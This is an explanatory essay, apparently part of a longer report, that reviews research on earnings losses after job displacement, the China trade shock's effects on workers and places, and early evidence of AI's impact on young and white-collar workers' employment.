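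Job adverts support the claim about choosier hiring, though perhaps not Huckfeldt's explanation for it. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers' skill requirements rose more in the metropolitan areas that the Great Recession of 2007–2009 hit harder. The requirements were still higher at the end of 2015, though they should have fallen as those areas recovered if weak demand were the only cause. Firms in the harder-hit areas had also invested more in equipment, and the effect was strongest in office occupations where work follows set procedures. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession sped up a change in technology.

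### When the old occupation needs new skills

Technology can push displaced workers into lower-paid occupations even without a recession. Someone can keep a job for years while the occupation changes, because the employer knows them and may still use older methods. If they lose that job, they have to compete for newly created ones, which use newer methods. Braxton and Taska argue that workers without the new skills then move to occupations where their old skills are still useful but the pay is lower.

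To measure technological change in each occupation, they used nearly all online job adverts in the United States, collected by the firm Burning Glass Technologies. They calculated how much the share of adverts asking for computer or software skills changed between 2007 and 2017. If the share for claims analysts had risen from 30% to 50%, for example, the measure would be 20 percentage points. Architects had the largest rise, while occupations in areas such as transport and food service had the smallest.

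Braxton and Taska combined this measure with the government survey that Huckfeldt used, taking 6,742 displaced workers who had found new jobs. One standard deviation of technological change is roughly the difference between an average occupation and one that changed faster than five-sixths of the others. Workers whose old occupation had changed by that much more had about 3.4% lower pay after displacement and were 14.6 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation. In the whole sample, 33.6% of workers made such a move.

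The direction of the moves fits Braxton and Taska's explanation. Among people who switched occupation, nearly 80% of those from the fastest-changing occupations went to one that asked for computer skills less often, compared with about 30% of those from the slowest-changing. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the fastest-changing occupations also tended to employ more graduates in desk jobs, and people who leave occupations with high computer requirements have more occupations with lower requirements to move into. Braxton and Taska's regressions control for education and for how much computing the old occupation already required in 2007, which should remove some of the problem but perhaps not all.

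The headline result, that technological change accounts for 45% of the decline in earnings after job loss, comes from a simulation. Braxton and Taska built a model economy with ten groups of occupations, in which technology improves by 1.5% a year and new jobs always use the latest version. They then removed its features in turn:

1. In the full model, job loss lowered earnings by 7.63%.
2. With no technological change, the fall was 4.16%. The difference is 45% of the original loss.
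3. When experience in an occupation also stopped raising pay, the fall was 1.53%. This accounts for another 34%.
4. The remaining 20% came from workers having to start again with lower wage offers and work back up.

The shares could change if the features were removed in a different order, because each one affects how much the others matter. The simulated loss is also far smaller than the lasting losses of around a quarter found in some event studies, so the 45% applies to a fairly modest drop in pay.

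The matched Social Security records provide a check that doesn't depend on the model. They cover about 8,000 people laid off between 2007 and 2015 and 166,000 who were not. Over roughly five years, a laid-off worker lost about $25,000 if their occupation's computer requirements had not changed, and about $41,000 if they had changed by an average amount. The difference is 40% of the larger loss, close to the simulated share. This pattern appeared only among people who switched occupations. Technological change made no significant difference for those who returned to their old occupation.

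Braxton and Taska also found a similar but smaller effect for 1982 to 2000, using newspaper adverts. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and also found that exposure to labour-saving technology lowered workers' earnings.

Braxton and Taska found that workers suffered after losing a job, whatever the cause, when their old occupation now required skills they lacked. This is different from technological displacement, because the occupations that changed fastest in their data were not shrinking on average. Pay in them grew slightly faster than elsewhere, and people in them were no more likely to lose their jobs. Shrinking occupations also cause problems for displaced workers, who the economist Sarah Bana found earn less and spend longer without work.

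An occupation can become much harder to re-enter even if employment in it doesn't fall. If AI changes what employers expect of claims analysts, a displaced analyst could end up in a lower-paid hotel job even though insurers employ as many analysts as before.

### Lost employers and lost matches

A displaced worker may instead earn less because their old firm paid unusually well. Economists estimate a firm's pay premium by following workers who move between firms. If people's pay tends to rise by 10% when they join an insurer and fall by 10% when they leave, the insurer pays a 10% premium.

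*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) applied this method in Washington State, where employers report hours as well as earnings. It followed 2,690 people who had worked for one employer for at least six years and lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010. Five years later they earned 16% less than the comparison group. Lower hourly wages accounted for about 70% of the gap and shorter hours for the rest.

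They split the change in hourly wages into three parts:

average change in ln(wage) = Δψ + Δμ + d

Δψ is the change in the employer's premium. Δμ is the change in match value, the amount a worker earns at a particular firm beyond what the firm's premium and the worker's usual pay would predict. For example, an analyst might earn more at one insurer than she could elsewhere because she knows its unusual policies well. The last term, d, is everything else, including lost seniority and any stigma from having been laid off.

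The lost premium explained only 17% of the wage loss and about 9% of the loss in total earnings. The lost match explained 57% of the wage loss, and neither factor explained the remaining 26%. The premium mattered little because 70% of the displaced workers moved to employers whose premium was at least as high as their old employer's, though these workers still took substantial wage cuts.

Premiums mattered more in Ohio. In *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025) found that workers displaced there between 2002 and 2008 had long-run earnings 22% lower than expected. Losing a favourable premium explained about a quarter of that loss, and half for workers laid off by manufacturing firms. In an earlier version of the study, the overall share stayed between 16% and 24% across different samples and definitions. In both states, then, most of the loss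 came from something other than the employer's pay policy.

The Washington results are compatible with occupational downgrading being the main cause of the wage loss or a fairly minor one, because the method has no term for occupation. When an analyst becomes a hotel clerk, most of her pay cut would appear as a lost match or in the remainder. So would most of the pay cut of someone who stayed in claims work but lost the advantage of knowing one insurer's policies.

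### Time without work

The length of a job search strongly predicts later earnings. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, used payroll records for workers aged 25 to 55 in five states, including California and North Carolina. They compared people who left shrinking firms according to how long they went without a job.

Of those who left in the spring of 2005, 80% had a new employer within two years, and half of these had one within the same quarter. Six years after the layoffs, those who found work in the same quarter had no earnings loss on average, while those who went without work for a year or more were earning over $3,000 a quarter less than expected. People who were out of work that long also tended to move to firms that paid lower premiums, while people who moved directly between jobs tended to join firms that paid higher ones.

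People who take a long time to find work may be less committed to working, or may live where there are few jobs. Fallick and colleagues tested several such explanations and found that the pattern held among men of prime working age, among people leaving the same firm, and in both strong and weak local labour markets. It also held when they allowed for how long each person had been out of work between earlier jobs.

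They doubt that the cause is skills fading with disuse, because even one full quarter without a job was associated with a large and lasting loss. If fading skills were the cause, three months without work should do much less harm than a year, and the damage should fade once people are back in work. The finding is a problem for any theory in which pay simply falls with skill, but less so for Huckfeldt's, in which a small loss of skill can be enough to push someone out of skilled work altogether.

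### Why the shares can't be added

These percentages, such as 45% for technology and 17% or 25% for employers, can't be combined into one breakdown, because they are shares of different losses and the causes overlap. Lachowska and colleagues divide up a loss in hourly wages five years after displacement, Moore and Scott-Clayton a loss in earnings, and Braxton and Taska a simulated loss.

The claims analyst's pay fell by $23,000. Suppose the insurer paid everyone $5,000 more than other employers would, and the hotel pays no premium. A study of employers would attribute 22% of her pay cut to the lost premium. Suppose also that claims analysts earn $16,000 more on average than front-desk clerks. A study of occupations would attribute 70% of the cut to downgrading. If analysts who found new jobs at once lost nothing, a study of joblessness could attribute the entire cut to her seven-month search,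 which would bring the total attributed to the three causes to 192%.

None of these studies would be wrong, because the causes overlap. Part of the $16,000 gap between the occupations exists because insurers, which employ many analysts, pay higher wages than other employers. The long search also contributed to her change of occupation, since she took the hotel job only after failing to find another insurer that was hiring. To separate the causes, a study would need data on each worker's occupation and employer before and after the job loss, and on the time spent out of work. Researchers would still have to decide how to count a long search that ends in a lower-paid occupation.

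### The objection from fast switchers

Many people who switch occupations quickly do well, which suggests that the move itself does not cause the loss. The German workers whom Hanushek and colleagues called adjusters changed occupation about as often as those they called casualties, but sooner. The American workers who found jobs within the same quarter lost nothing on average.

This is good evidence against switching itself as a cause of the loss, but much weaker evidence against downgrading, because people who switch quickly may be moving up or sideways, and Huckfeldt's upward movers did no worse than those who stayed. Fallick and colleagues' payroll records don't show occupations, so we can't tell from them how many of the fast movers went into lower-paid ones.

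Finding work quickly may also result from having good prospects. An analyst with an offer from a rival insurer accepts it within days, while one with no offers keeps looking and eventually takes the hotel job. Some of the people who moved quickly had probably arranged their new jobs before they left, since about a quarter of the real departures in Canadian mass layoffs were people quitting. Fallick and colleagues found the same link between speed and earnings among people leaving healthy firms, which they take as a sign of a common mechanism. But the link would also appear in both groups if people with good offers move quickly wherever they work. They cite other research in which longer joblessness itself lowered later earnings, so finding work quickly probably does account for some of the benefit.

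Finding a job quickly doesn't seem to protect displaced workers from the larger pay losses associated with technological change in their occupation. Braxton and Taska divided displaced workers into those out of work for seven weeks or less and those out for longer. One standard deviation more technological change was associated with a pay loss about 3.4% larger in the first group and about 3.3% larger in the second. Braxton and Taska infer that these workers had fallen behind while still in their old jobs.

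## Trade shocks: harm to workers and harm to places

When a single factory closes, its workers can look for jobs at similar factories nearby. A trade shock makes those jobs harder to find, because imports take customers from many employers in the same industry at once. Suppose a town has five furniture makers and one goes bankrupt because its owners quarrel. The other four pick up its orders and may hire its upholsterers. If cheap imports caused the bankruptcy, the other four are probably cutting staff too. The upholsterers then compete with each other for work in warehouses and shops, which holds down pay there. The shops also lose customers because so many people have lost their wages.

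The China shock is a useful precedent for AI, which could similarly reduce office jobs if many employers need fewer people for the same tasks. Economists have measured the shock in unusual detail. U.S. imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars, while exports to China reached only $57 billion. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. Automation was also removing factory jobs, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the fall imports caused.

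### Measuring a place's exposure

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared places that made the goods China was starting to export with places that made other things. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. They then calculated each zone's exposure in four steps:

1. For each of 397 manufacturing industries, find how much U.S. imports from China grew.
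2. Assign each zone a share of that growth equal to its share of the industry's national workforce.
3. Add up the amounts for all industries.
4. Divide by the number of workers in the zone, including those outside manufacturing.

As a formula,

exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

where Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers in zone i and industry j, Lⱼ is the industry's national workforce, Lᵢ is the zone's total workforce and ΔMⱼ is the growth in imports.

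For example, suppose furniture imports grow by $10 billion and toy imports by $5 billion. If a zone has 2% of the country's furniture workers and 1% of its toy workers, its share of that growth is $200 million plus $50 million, or $250 million. If the zone has 100,000 workers, its exposure is $2,500 per worker.

A zone with many factories could still have low exposure if those factories made goods that China hardly exported. The share of manufacturing in local employment explained less than a quarter of the variation in exposure. Among large zones, San Jose and Providence had the highest exposure, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando had the lowest.

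### Why other countries' imports help

Imports can also rise because Americans want to buy more. If sofas become fashionable, furniture imports and American furniture jobs may grow together, which makes imports look harmless. Autor and colleagues therefore used China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Denmark, Germany and Japan, to predict each zone's exposure. An American fashion for sofas shouldn't affect what Danes buy from China, but better Chinese factories should raise sales in both Denmark and the United States. They also used workforce figures from ten years earlier, in case firms had already changed their hiring because they expected Chinese competition.

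This correction more than tripled the estimated effect on manufacturing employment. The method would still understate the harm from imports if demand for mobile phones rose in all rich countries at once, and overstate it if new technology was shrinking the same industries in all of them. But the zones later hit by Chinese imports had not been losing manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s, so a long-running local decline is unlikely to explain the result.

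### What happened in exposed places

The table shows the estimated effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over ten years. That is roughly the difference in exposure between zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 2000 to 2007.

| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 more imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, as a share of working-age people | −0.60 percentage points |
| Other jobs | −0.18 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
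| Unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly pay | −0.76% |
| Government benefits per resident | +$58 a year |

Other local employers didn't make up for the lost factory jobs, and Autor and colleagues found no clear sign that people moved away. Most of the fall in employment came from people leaving the labour force. The employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points among people with no college education and by 0.42 percentage points among those with at least some college.

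Pay fell outside manufacturing but did not fall detectably within it. The most productive factory workers probably kept their jobs, which would have held up average factory pay. In other local jobs, weaker demand and competition from former factory workers would both have lowered pay, as in the furniture town.

About one in ten people who lost employment began receiving federal disability insurance. Disability payments rose by $8.40 per resident, unemployment benefits by $3.42, and Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lose jobs to imports, by 23 cents. Household wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, far more than the extra benefits replaced.

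### What happened to exposed workers

A zone's average earnings can fall because the same workers earn less or because different people now live there. To separate the two, researchers have to follow individuals. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) used Social Security records for 508,129 people who had worked steadily from 1988 to 1991, about a fifth of them in manufacturing. It measured each person's exposure to imports by the import growth in the industry they worked in at the start, even if they later left it.

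"Trade Adjustment: Worker-Level Evidence" compares a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of trade exposure with one at the 25th. Between 1992 and 2007, the more exposed worker's total earnings were lower by 46% of one year's initial pay. Most of the gap came from lower earnings in years when they worked, and very little from whole years without a job.

Davis and von Wachter found that displaced men lost much more, 1.7 years of pay over 20 years. But the 46% is an average that includes people who never lost their jobs. If imports had displaced one in four of the more exposed workers and had not affected anyone else, each displaced worker would have lost about 1.8 years of pay.

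The losses also depended heavily on workers' initial pay. Among the lowest-paid third, workers at the 75th percentile of exposure lost 1.2 years of initial pay more than those at the 25th percentile. The difference was about 0.7 years for the middle third and close to zero for the best-paid third.

Relative to their initial pay, all three groups lost similar amounts at their original employers. The best-paid workers made up about a quarter of that loss at other manufacturers and most of the rest outside manufacturing. The lowest-paid workers mostly found new jobs at other manufacturers, where they often faced Chinese competition again, and their earnings didn't recover. Autor and colleagues suggest that factory jobs may still have paid these workers more than any other work they could get, so staying in manufacturing was reasonable even as pay fell.

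When workers left may also have affected how much they lost. Exposure to imports made low-paid workers more likely to leave during a mass layoff and high-paid workers more likely to leave before one. The high-paid workers who left early resemble the Canadians who quit shrinking firms and lost less than those who were laid off.

The near-zero loss for well-paid workers is encouraging for office workers, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that includes a loss of more than a quarter of a year's pay. Studies of mass layoffs have generally found that high-paid and low-paid workers do about equally badly, so high pay doesn't reliably protect people who lose their jobs.

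### Jobs came back, mostly for other people

A place can recover from a trade shock even if the workers who lost their jobs do not. A hypothetical town has 1,000 working-age adults, 700 of them employed, when its factory cuts 100 jobs. Fifteen years later, clinics, schools and shops have added 130 jobs, and the working-age population has grown to 1,080. The town now has 730 jobs, more than before the cuts, but its employment rate has fallen from 70% to about 68%. Most of the new jobs could have gone to people who were children at the time of the cuts.

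*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern in census and payroll records for 2000 to 2019. The table compares a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with a zone of average exposure. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| Difference in the change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
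| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, in percentage points | −1.4 | about −1 |

The lost manufacturing jobs never returned. By 2019 growth elsewhere had more than replaced them, but population had grown faster still, so the employment rate remained lower. (The 2019 gap in the employment rate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.)

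More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, with most of the rest in shops, restaurants and hotels. About 62% of the net job gain was in the lowest third of earnings, and only 6% in the top third. Women, college graduates, and Hispanic and Asian workers gained the most, while U.S.-born white and Black workers without degrees bore nearly all the net losses.

Autor and colleagues also followed people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2019, workers from more exposed zones were almost as likely to have a job as those from less exposed zones, but they had moved towards industries that paid lower premiums. For each standard deviation of exposure, the share of workers employed outside manufacturing in their original zone rose by 2.5 percentage points, and the share employed in a different zone fell by 1.6 points.

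The fall in moves to other zones surprised economists, who had expected people to leave places that were losing jobs. Autor and colleagues suggest that cheaper housing gave workers a reason to stay. They also suggest that as those workers aged, Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people, brought money into the area and created jobs in health care. They haven't tested this explanation.

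Manufacturing employment shrank in these places largely because fewer young men without degrees took factory jobs. Many of these men never had a factory job to lose, so studies of displaced workers don't include them. Such studies would also leave out graduates whom firms decline to hire because of AI.

### The cost of changing occupation

Workers may stay in a declining line of work because leaving it is expensive. *Quantifying the Distributional Implications of Trade* (Traiberman, 2015) estimated this cost from the careers of Danish workers, using more than two million observations a year.

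In the model, workers choose an occupation each year by weighing its pay, other attractions and future prospects against the cost of switching, which includes searching for a job and learning the work. Nobody can observe this cost directly, so Traiberman inferred it from people's choices. If machine operators could earn much more as technicians but hardly any make the move, the estimated cost of that move is high.

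The median cost was about ten years' income. Moving to another sector in the same occupation cost only about a third as much as changing occupation within a sector. The costs also rose with age, which pushed older workers to take low-paid occupations or stop working when demand for their old work fell.

Hardly anyone would pay ten years' income to change occupation. The model includes chance events, such as an unexpected job offer, that lower a particular person's cost of moving, and people tend to move when one occurs. The estimate may also count barriers that aren't costs to the worker. If employers refuse to hire former machine operators as technicians, the model may treat their refusal as a high cost of switching.

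The comparison between the two kinds of move is more useful than the ten-year figure. Traiberman also found that workers mostly moved between similar occupations, where pay tends to rise and fall together. An upholsterer who becomes a carpet fitter may avoid an expensive change but find that pay is falling in the new occupation too.

### Disputes over the national effect

These studies measure harm to particular workers and places, which could coexist with a gain for the country. *The China shock*, a research review by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, considers both the consumer benefits of trade and the costs of adjusting to it. Chinese imports lowered prices for shoppers everywhere, including those in exposed towns. Lower prices matter a great deal in judging whether trade was worthwhile overall, but they do little for an upholsterer who has lost a quarter of her income, since she gets roughly the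 same discount as everyone else.

Trade can also create jobs, through exports or cheaper parts for American manufacturers. When Autor and colleagues subtracted exports to China from imports, the estimated loss of manufacturing employment per $1,000 fell from 0.60 to 0.45 percentage points. Feenstra and colleagues found that globalisation on balance increased U.S. manufacturing employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with how much manufacturing employment fell in those years.

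*The China Syndrome* estimates that import competition from China eliminated 1.53 million US manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, about 21% of the decline in manufacturing employment relative to population. Autor and colleagues multiplied their local estimate by the national growth in imports per worker and the working-age population, counting only the 48% of import growth that they attributed to changes in China's ability to supply goods. Counting all import growth would raise the estimate to about 3.2 million.

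Both totals depend on the assumption that places with no exposure were unaffected. If an exposed town loses 1,000 jobs while an unexposed one gains 300 by exporting to China, the gap between them is 1,300, but the country has lost only 700. If the unexposed town instead loses 300 jobs, the gap is 700 and the country's loss is 1,300. Comparisons between places can't show which case is closer to the truth, so the national totals are much less certain than the local differences.

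For a forecast about AI politics, the local differences probably matter more. Even a loss of 1.53 million jobs over 17 years averages only 90,000 a year, which is small relative to the American labour market. The losses were severe because they were concentrated in particular places, continued for years, and left many workers with few good jobs nearby.

### Does office work share these conditions?

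Office jobs are less tied to particular towns than furniture or toy making, because every area has hospitals, schools, banks and local governments that employ administrators and bookkeepers. If Chakravorti is right that the AI revolt will come from knowledge-economy cities, the harm would fall on very different places from those the China shock hit. Evidence from earlier office technology offers some support for this. Autor and colleagues report that local exposure to computerisation, which also threatened routine clerical work, was essentially uncorrelated with local exposure to imports.

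A city's share of office workers would still be a poor guide to its losses, just as the share of manufacturing was a poor guide to import exposure. A city where insurers process claims could suffer far more than a university city with as many office workers. Measures of AI exposure can't show which city would lose more, because they only count tasks, while the trade studies measured actual growth in competing imports. To repeat the method for AI, researchers would need to know how far employers' demand for each occupation had fallen and combine that with each area's mix of occupations.

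San Jose was among the cities most exposed to Chinese imports, but its high-wage jobs outside manufacturing grew so fast that Autor and colleagues left it out of their 2025 analysis. A technology centre that loses programming jobs to AI might recover in the same way if another well-paid industry there is growing.

The China shock was also gradual. Import competition built up over 16 years, with about three-quarters of the increase after 1999, and workers' losses grew as it did. AI could spread faster because employers can buy software without waiting for anyone to build a factory. But firms still have to reorganise their work around it, which may slow the change and let more of the adjustment happen through retirement and reduced hiring.

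The hardest condition to judge is whether displaced office workers could find similar work elsewhere. Well-paid workers escaped the China shock mainly by leaving manufacturing. An accountant at a furniture maker could do much the same work at a hospital, and Traiberman's estimates suggest that this kind of move is relatively easy. If AI reduces demand for accountants, the hospital will need fewer too. She would then have to change occupation, which is harder, and the success of well-paid workers in the trade studies would tell us little about how she would fare.

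## What AI has done to white-collar jobs so far

The political argument depends on AI displacing many white-collar workers, but people use "AI displacement" to mean three things: employers dismissing staff, employers not hiring, and changes to the pay or tasks of people who keep their jobs.

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims analysts and needs only 80 once AI handles routine claims. About ten leave voluntarily each year, and the insurer normally replaces them. It could dismiss 20, or it could stop hiring and reach 80 in two years without dismissing anyone. It could also keep all 100, have them check the software's decisions and give them smaller raises.

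Only the 20 dismissed analysts would match the people in studies of displaced workers. If the insurer stops hiring instead, nobody can identify the 20 people who would have been hired. Analysts who stay but get smaller raises would be in those studies' comparison group. If AI slowed raises for analysts at every insurer, the dismissed analysts' measured loss would shrink, even though nobody was better off.

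An insurer's headcount falls whether it dismisses people or stops replacing those who leave, so researchers have to count hires and exits separately to tell the two apart.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), use records from the payroll company ADP. Their August 2026 update covers a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They ranked occupations by how far large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could do the tasks involved, then divided the occupations into fifths.

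They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample. The youngest workers did much worse. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure combines the two:

0.89 / 1.10 − 1 = −19%

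Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in other occupations. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations.

Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. Both came from a regression that compared young workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of a firm's general troubles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the simpler comparison, which needs no modelling choices. They report that improving their data processing changed the within-firm estimates more than the simple ones. On the simple measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19%. The earlier 13% figure can't be used to measure that growth because it came from the regression.

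The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the fall was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If firms had been dismissing young workers because of AI, exits should have risen in the most exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

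### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

AI may not have caused the fall in hiring. The U.S. central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those dates, too early for ChatGPT to have started the decline. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and remote work may have made juniors harder to train.

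Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adding controls to a regression for 22- to 25-year-olds. The table shows how far employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth.

| What the regression allows for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Scope for working from home | −15.2 |
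| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Interest rates hardly matter in this test, partly because the occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office work. The timing is better evidence, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

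Over-hiring in technology can't explain much either, since the results look similar without computer occupations or technology firms. A broader pandemic boom explains part of the longer-run fall. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

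Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the effects of that may have been mistaken for effects of AI. But language models are good at the written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. The data can't show which explanation is right.

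A general hiring slowdown could also look like an AI effect. Young people depend most on new hiring, and occupations exposed to AI tend to recruit straight from college, so a slowdown across the economy would hit young workers in those occupations hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

They also found that employment of young workers fell most where people use AI to do tasks outright, not where they mainly use it for help. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that pattern. I still wouldn't treat the 19% as the effect of AI, and the researchers don't either.

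The gap may also be this large only among ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and disagreed most for education, health and public administration. The payroll figures are therefore a better guide to banks and consultancies than to hospitals and schools.

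### Young workers without degrees, and unemployed graduates

National data point to a different group of young workers. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. The latest version, from November 2026, splits occupations' tasks into about 99,000 smaller pieces of work. Three language models then rated how much of each piece AI could do at four stages of AI development, from before chatbots to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

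They compared outcomes in the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 across occupations that had similar workforces but different increases in exposure. The estimates below are for an increase in exposure that is one standard deviation larger, roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computer occupation.

| Group | Number of workers, in log points | Unemployment rate, in percentage points |
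|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.9 | +0.16 |
| Under 30 | −8.2 | −0.04 |
| Under 30 without a degree | −9.8 | −0.54 |
| Graduates of all ages | +2.8 | +0.55 |

Only the two falls among workers under 30 and the rise in graduates' unemployment are statistically significant. The same method shows no fall in young workers' employment in the years before ChatGPT.

Office support accounts for 42% of the estimated fall in employment among workers under 30 in exposed occupations, and customer service alone for about a quarter. Computer occupations, which feature in news stories about the fall, account for 2%. The fall is measured relative to less exposed occupations, so it also reflects growth there. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations with small increases in exposure, such as nursing, where employment of young people held up or grew.

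Unemployment among young workers didn't rise with their occupation's exposure to AI, which again suggests that employers hired fewer of them rather than laying more off. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it would count someone who lost a customer service job as an unemployed customer service worker, but not someone who never got one.

Under the same rule, the unemployed graduates had worked in exposed occupations, so the rise in their unemployment is the closest thing in these data to displacement. Dominski and colleagues conclude that more of them lost jobs, even as the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in those occupations grew. That may be right, but unemployment also rises when people take longer to find work. If 1% of an occupation's graduates lose their jobs each month and search for three months, about 3% are unemployed at any time. If the search lengthens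 to three and a half months, the rate rises to 3.5% without any increase in job losses. The journalist Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman Sachs economists have found that workers who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find another. Longer searches could therefore account for much of the increase in graduates' unemployment.

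The fall among young workers is about 8% in comparisons that end in 2026 but only 3% to 5% in those that end in 2025, so the larger figure depends on two quarters of data. Adjusting for how common remote work is in each occupation reduces the fall by up to half.

Other studies differ on whether AI has harmed young workers. Dominski and colleagues cite research using Nordic administrative records that found little effect, and a study by Fairlie and Wu that found no rise in unemployment among recent American graduates up to the summer of 2026. SIEPR, however, reports Federal Reserve figures showing 5.6% unemployment among recent graduates in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

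### Pay and tasks in the jobs that remain

So far AI has had little visible effect on pay. In the ADP records, base pay changed similarly in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, those in exposed jobs got slightly smaller real raises, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs, so some pay cuts could be missing from these records.

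Dominski and colleagues found that average hourly earnings rose by about 2% with each standard deviation of AI exposure. The increase disappeared when they compared workers with similar characteristics, so it came from changes in who was employed rather than from raises. For example, average pay rises when an office stops hiring junior staff, even if nobody's pay changes.

AI has so far changed workers' tasks more than their pay. A large Danish study, summarised by SIEPR, found that workers who adopted AI reorganised their tasks and time, but that AI had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. If Braxton and Taska's findings on computer skills carry over to AI, the harm from these changes will appear only when workers lose their jobs.

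### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most direct count of dismissals comes from company announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. According to its latest figures, reported in a Chinese financial news item, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, and 214,218 since the count began in 2023. Goldman Sachs's own count is 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

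The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies widely by month, with a record 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), insurers and makers of consumer products have joined technology companies in citing AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November, their most in any month on record (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

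The 21% share makes AI look more important than it is. It rose partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts in total than in the same months of 2025. This year's AI cuts would be 12% of the total for those months. AI cuts also average about 13,000 a month, while American employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts announcements and the second counts actual departures.

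Attributions can overstate AI's role for several reasons:

- Blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales or too much hiring. Kate Fortmueller, a labour researcher whom Cameron interviewed, thinks chief executives often do this.
- Some firms cut staff to pay for AI. No software does those workers' old jobs, so other employers may still want them.
- Announcements include plans that may take years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and some of that could happen through retirement.

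Counts of AI layoffs can also understate the jobs lost to AI, because they include only employers that announce layoffs and name AI as the reason. They leave out a firm that shrinks a team by not replacing people who leave. They also leave out a call centre that closes because its main client has installed a chatbot, if the call centre gives the lost contract as the reason.

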